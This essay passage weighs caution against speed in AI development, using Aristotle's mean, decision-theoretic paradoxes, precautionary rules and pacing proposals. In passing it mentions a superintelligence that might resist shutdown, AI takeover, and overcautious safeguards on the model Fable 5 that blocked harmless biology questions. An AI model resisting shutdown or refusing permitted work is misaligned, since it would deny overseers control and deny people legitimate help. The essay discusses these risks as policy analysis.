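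Mistakes are easier to forgive when people can undo them. Congress dropped the saccharin warning in 2000, but asbestos is still in the walls of old buildings and lead from car exhausts is still in the soil. With AI, only some mistakes can be undone. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 because the model ran on computers it controlled, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a superintelligence might resist being switched off. Accelerationists add that the effects of caution can be irreversible too. Engineers have taken many of Germany's closed reactors apart, and a later change in government policy cannot restore the sight of a child who went blind for lack of vitamin A.

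The DNA pause led to a meeting at which scientists decided how to resume, while opponents of golden rice never agreed on a test that would satisfy them. But a deadline alone isn't enough. The leaded gasoline pause ended after seven months, which was too short to detect a slow poison. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days has a clear end, but it may be too short for evaluators to find a serious fault. A ban on superintelligence would have no end date, and its supporters have not agreed on what evidence would be enough to lift it. Accelerationists will compare that to golden rice. The cautious can answer that a fixed date would repeat the mistake made with gasoline, but their case would be stronger if they named the tests an AI system must pass before they would let it go ahead.

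## How can one find the mean between timidity and recklessness?

Aristotle admits that the mean is hard to hit. Anyone can get angry or spend money, he writes near the end of the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but it isn't easy to do so with the right person, at the right time and in the right amount. He advises people who can't see the mean clearly to keep further from the worse extreme, lean against their own inclination, and be suspicious of whatever pleases them.

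### Which error is worse?

Aristotle illustrates the advice to keep away from the worse extreme with a line from the *Odyssey*: "Hold the ship out beyond that surf and spray." In the poem, Odysseus must sail between Charybdis, a whirlpool that would swallow his whole ship, and Scylla, a six-headed monster that can snatch a sailor with each head. The witch Circe advises him to stay close to Scylla, because it is better to mourn six men than the entire crew. He follows her advice and loses six men to Scylla.

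If AI could kill everyone, Circe's reasoning favors caution, since a delay would lead to fewer deaths than a catastrophe. But Odysseus knew that the whirlpool was there, and he lost men to Scylla only once on that passage. Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would happen, and a ban would keep causing deaths for as long as it lasted. So how cautious to be depends on the size of the danger and the length of the delay.

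Aristotle thought cowardice was further from courage than rashness is, mainly because rashness looks more like courage. A techno-optimist could cite this in reply. The resemblance may be a reason to think better of a rash soldier than of a cowardly one, but it has nothing to do with how much damage each does. A general who rashly loses his whole army usually does more harm than one who timidly misses a chance to attack.

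### Which way does each group lean?

Aristotle tells us to notice which error we drift towards and to drag ourselves the other way, as people do when they straighten a bent stick. We can recognize the error by what we enjoy and what we find painful.

AI developers tend towards speed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes how hard it is for people to feel that they shouldn't join a project as deep and interesting as understanding minds well enough to make new ones from mathematics. Money also pushes developers to hurry. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a post by a supporter of the July letter on pacing, warns that market competition and debt will make the two leading companies rush. On the LessWrong forum, rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complains that the companies released stronger models even after their leaders agreed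 on pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

A developer who concludes that his own company should keep building has therefore reached the conclusion he was already most likely to reach, so he should examine it harder than any other. He should be almost as careful if he concludes that everyone should slow down together. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the call for pacing may be sincere, but that extra time would also be strategically useful to the leading companies.

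Investors probably favour speed even more than developers do. They can lose only what they put in, their possible gains have no such limit, and strangers would bear most of the harm from a disaster.

It isn't safe to guess which way a person leans from the camp he belongs to. Campaigners have reasons to lean towards alarm, since someone who has spent ten years warning about a danger may find it painful to learn that the danger is small, and donors prefer urgent causes. But Grace noticed the opposite inclination among people who feared that AI would cause human extinction. For years, she writes, most of those she knew hardly considered trying to slow AI down. Some disliked siding with the Luddites or getting in the way of other people's projects. Others hoped AI would arrive in time to save their own lives.

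The public probably leans towards caution. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are statistically larger. Cancer is familiar, and a missing cure is a gain that never came, whereas a rogue AI would be a new kind of loss. A voter who wants AI slowed down should therefore ask who would get treatment later as a result. Sunstein adds that people can be too optimistic, and ignore a small risk because thinking about it makes them anxious.

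Aristotle says that we don't judge pleasure impartially, and that we should treat it as the elders of Troy treated Helen, admiring her beauty but wanting to send her home. The most agreeable belief for an accelerationist is that AI will save his life and isn't dangerous, while for an advocate of caution it is that patients would lose nothing by waiting. Either belief makes a painful choice easy, so whoever holds it should demand better evidence for it than for an unwelcome one.

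Developers who know they are biased towards speed can still overcorrect, because knowing about the bias doesn't tell them how strong it is. Aristotle thinks reasoning alone can't determine how far a person may stray from the mean before he deserves blame. That depends on the particular facts, and "the decision rests with perception".

### Can a formula do the work?

Many economists and philosophers would like a firmer guide than perception. The usual formula is expected value, which Bostrom used to calculate when to launch superintelligence. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that this formula and all its rivals sometimes give answers that are hard to accept. They use "timid" and "reckless" as technical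 terms for ways of ranking gambles, not as descriptions of character.

They imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that has a 99.9 percent chance of working. You accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999² (about 99.8 percent), and keeps multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After *n* trades, you have a 0.999ⁿ chance of living another 10ⁿ years.

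| Trades | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰·⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good because it raises the expected number of years almost tenfold. But if you accept all 50,000, you give up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

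Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to go wrong somewhere in cases like this:

- A *timid* theory holds that, at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- A *reckless* theory holds that a tiny enough chance is never too tiny. However good a sure thing is, and however small the probability, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better.
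- A *non-transitive* theory allows *A* to be better than *B*, and *B* better than *C*, without *A* being better than *C*.

The proof starts with a theory that isn't timid. On such a theory, for any payoff, some larger one will compensate you for a slight fall in the odds. By repeating such trades, the devil can bring your chance down from certainty to any level he likes, with each ticket better than the one before. If the ranking is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless. A theory that is neither timid nor reckless must therefore be non-transitive.

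Rejecting transitivity is an awkward way to avoid both timidity and recklessness. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the previous one, but prefers the first ticket to the last, might pay the devil a fee to get the first one back and then start trading again.

The natural defense of timidity is that value has an upper limit. Perhaps after ten billion happy years another ninety billion would add almost nothing. This is harder to believe about saving lives. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of being switched on, and if it is, it saves 1,000 people. Engineers redesign it to save 10,000, but one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. They then redesign it to save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each change is surely an improvement. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works and nobody if it malfunctions. Since every change was an improvement,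 the final machine should be better than the original. But a theory that is timid about this case implies that it isn't, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 to 9.9 percent.

Timidity can also make a decision depend on unrelated facts. If value has an upper limit and many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe may already be so close to that limit that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add only a trivial amount of value.

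Recklessness also has absurd results. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite good. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principle behind their argument about distant galaxies is inconsistent with recklessness, so one can't simply use the principle to support a reckless theory. He thinks all the remaining consistent views are very strange.

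People on both sides of the AI dispute can be reckless in this technical sense. An accelerationist is reckless if he would trade an ordinary lifespan for any chance, no matter how small, of a long enough life. Beckstead and Thomas also define recklessness about losses, which means accepting a great harm for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. Someone who would keep everyone poor and sick to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction is reckless by this definition, though accelerationists would call him timid. He would be timid in the technical sense if he refused the slightest extra risk to humanity's survival no matter how much better the future would be.

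The AI dispute is mostly about probabilities such as 1 or 10 percent, where expected value gives less strange answers. A summary by Tomi Francis gives everyday examples that we can judge without any theory. It is timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate winning tomorrow's lottery.

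Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without astronomical numbers, already supports much more government spending on preventing disasters. They don't think democratic governments should be guided by the value of the far future, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. A formula is therefore useful for checking whether a year's delay is worth it, but much less trustworthy when the answer depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number.

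### Rules for acting under uncertainty

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for dangers that nobody can measure. Sunstein accepts its weak versions, which only rule out using a lack of proof as a reason to put off sensible precautions. He objects to strong versions, which require regulation whenever an activity might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. He argues that a strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing.

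One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the arsenic allowed under the old limit might have been killing more than 100 people a year, so the principle seems to require a stricter one. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But making people poorer also harms their health. Some researchers estimate that every $7 million spent on regulation leads to one death, and others put the figure at $50 million. The stricter limit might therefore cause four to nearly 30 deaths a year, so the principle forbids the stricter limit too.

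Similarly, a strong precautionary principle forbids both building superintelligence, because it might kill everyone, and pausing AI development, because patients might die waiting. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the dangers. So an advocate of caution has to explain why going ahead is more dangerous than waiting, and can't just say "better safe than sorry".

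Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, tried to defend the precautionary principle by narrowing it. His *A core precautionary principle* (2006) uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is normally foolish, since it would stop anyone from crossing a road. Following John Rawls, Gardiner thinks it is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could face something intolerable under the other options. He also limits the rule to realistic dangers. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls this kind of limit the "anti-paranoia requirement".

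Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has published the argument that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. Nobody has reliable odds for an AI catastrophe, which would certainly be intolerable. But some people care a great deal about the possible gains. A patient with pancreatic cancer minds waiting a year for better medicine, even if a healthy person may not. Sunstein also considers AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, where he calls maximin tempting but sees serious problems with it.

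The cautious option must also be safe. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) objects that philosophers who apply such a rule to the climate assume that the remedy is known and fairly inexpensive. Nobody knows in detail how to run the world without fossil fuels, and some of the measures could themselves be catastrophic. This objection is weak against delaying AI development by a few months, which would do limited harm, but much stronger against a permanent worldwide ban, which might lead to tyranny or to war between nuclear powers. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a short slowdown better than a permanent ban.

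In 2004 the transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed an opposite rule, the proactionary principle. It starts from people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict that freedom. They must judge risks by the available science rather than popular fears, count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger. The principle also gives immediate and well-established threats priority over distant and uncertain ones.

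The proactionary principle is a better rule than cautious people tend to think. It allows precautions and treats irreversible harm as worse than temporary harm. It also requires counting forgone benefits, which answers Sunstein's complaint. But a rule that requires proof before acting will come too late if the first clear proof that a superintelligence is uncontrollable is a loss of control.

Another proposal that tries to avoid choosing between speed and safety is "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put forward in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. His proposal is close to Nielsen's coceleration but puts more emphasis on keeping power away from any central authority. An accelerationist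 and a safety researcher could both support nearly everything on Buterin's list.

A general AI model helps attackers as well as defenders, since the skill that finds a flaw in a program can be used to repair it or to break in. Buterin saw that defense might not be enough. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested that his version of acceleration include a way for the world to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

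In his case for pacing, Rao adapts a soldiers' saying. Applied to AI, it means that an industry that hurries will fumble and end up slower. A serious AI disaster might frighten governments into stopping everything for decades, much as Chernobyl did lasting damage to nuclear power, so a modest slowdown that prevented it would bring the cures sooner. Rao is not an ally of the safety movement. Four days later, he published an essay about effective altruists, writing in the subtitle that they promise to solve AI safety and adding, "Now we have two problems."

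The saying is good advice only if the slower pace is smoother. A company that delays a model for two months and tests nothing in that time gains nothing from the delay. The saying also doesn't support a permanent ban, because it is advice about how to reach a goal, and a permanent ban would prevent anyone from reaching it.

### Signs of both vices

None of these rules can replace judgment, but together they suggest questions to ask about any AI policy, and the answers can show whether the policy is too cautious or not cautious enough.

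| Question | Sign of over-caution | Sign of recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence would change the policy? | Nothing would be enough to go ahead | Nothing would be enough to stop |
| What will people do in the meantime? | Nobody has a use for the time gained | Nobody has a plan for the dangers that speed brings closer |
| Whom does the calculation leave out? | Those who lose by waiting | Those who bear the risk without agreeing to it |
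| What does the policy cover? | It restricts harmless uses too | It frees the most dangerous uses too |

The evidence has to be something people could get. In effect, no evidence would satisfy a regulator who asks for proof that an AI system can never do harm. A developer makes the matching mistake if he promises to stop when a model proves dangerous but treats every failed test as a fault to patch before launch.

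The claim that researchers will use extra time for safety work means more if somebody has said which problems they will work on and who will pay. An accelerationist who leaves that work to AI needs some way of checking the AI's solutions.

As an example of uncounted losses, Grace says the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Any restriction on AI medicine should come with an estimate of what patients would lose. Accelerationists should likewise count the expected deaths from a catastrophe.

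The safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from answering basic biology questions blocked many harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. The opposite fault is to argue for letting AI systems redesign themselves without supervision by citing AI tutors and cancer drugs, neither of which requires that.

A policy can pass all these tests and still be wrong if its supporters have misjudged the size of the danger. But someone who fails several of them probably didn't reach his view by weighing the danger.

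### What each position has to assume

Supporters of an indefinite ban on superintelligence can pass the test about evidence if they say what would end the ban. In the *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate*, the physicist Max Tegmark defends a ban that would last until there is strong public support and a consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable. This is a real condition, but it is vague. If "consensus" means agreement among nearly all experts, a small group of pessimists could keep the ban in place forever, but requiring only a majority might end it too early. Supporters can pass the test about time by funding safety research or Yudkowsky's project of making people more intelligent. A ban that left existing medical tools alone would do better on the test about scope than one that limited all large computers.

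The ban is still prudent only under strong assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day, each year of delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point to save as many living people as it loses, so a 20-year ban would have to cut it by about 15 points. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent, as Geoffrey Irving does, can easily believe that, but someone who accepts the median researcher's 5 percent can't, because the ban could cut the risk by five points at most. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the ban would have to cut the risk by about 1.5 points, which even the median researcher could believe. Supporters of a ban must also assume that governments can enforce it, that a shorter delay wouldn't do nearly as well, and that the enforcers wouldn't become a comparable danger.

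Pacing AI is easier to justify. In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identifies three assumptions behind the July letter: that AI companies are close to fully automating their research, that this automation poses serious risks, and that preparing a way to slow it down is a good response. Even if superintelligence would end all deaths at once, cutting the risk by less than one percentage point, rather than 15, would be enough to justify a year's delay.

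Whether pacing passes the tests depends on details that are mostly missing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't follow. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". That gives pacing an end point, but the companies would still have to agree on the bars.

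*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offers one of the more concrete plans. AI companies would disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and limit the share that goes into making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 64 percent to 19, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4 percent to 11. Patients and schools could then use today's models more while the next ones came more slowly. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI abilities by about a year. They say this is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. The plan therefore does well on scope and on the use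 of time.

Pacing can also fail the tests for recklessness. Its supporters should say what result would lead them to call for a stop instead of a slowdown. Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, and if no discovery about his own models could change his mind, he has the same fault as a regulator who would never be satisfied by any evidence. Karpf points to a related weakness in Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank regulators. Banks listen to regulators because governments can punish them, but an evaluator invited in by a company can't punish that company.

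Opposing any slowdown is prudent if the danger is very small or if extra time would do almost nothing to reduce it. Matthew Barnett believes both. But a techno-optimist who puts the danger at 5 percent would have to be very pessimistic about safety research to oppose a one-year delay. If superintelligence would prevent every death, they would have to believe that another year of safety work would remove less than about a seventh of the danger. If it would prevent only a tenth of deaths, they would have to believe that the year would remove less than about 1.5 percent of the danger.

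Many opponents of a slowdown have a more cheerful reason. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that people who aren't very worried often expect AI to match human thinkers soon but to change the physical world slowly. Mowshowitz made a similar observation about opponents of the July letter, who he thinks expect progress that is fast by historical standards but not all that fast. If the physical world does change slowly, engineers will have time to correct mistakes, but cures and wealth will also come gradually.

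Others expect a much faster change. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a view in which AI soon automates the work of improving AI, and the resulting system quickly surpasses the most capable people at almost everything and transforms the world very shortly after it arrives. On this view, a great many people could die because of a delay, but developers would also have little time to notice and correct an error. Someone who expects this can prudently oppose any slowdown only if they believe developers will know how to control a superintelligence by the time they build one, though Anthropic, for one, has no plan for that yet.
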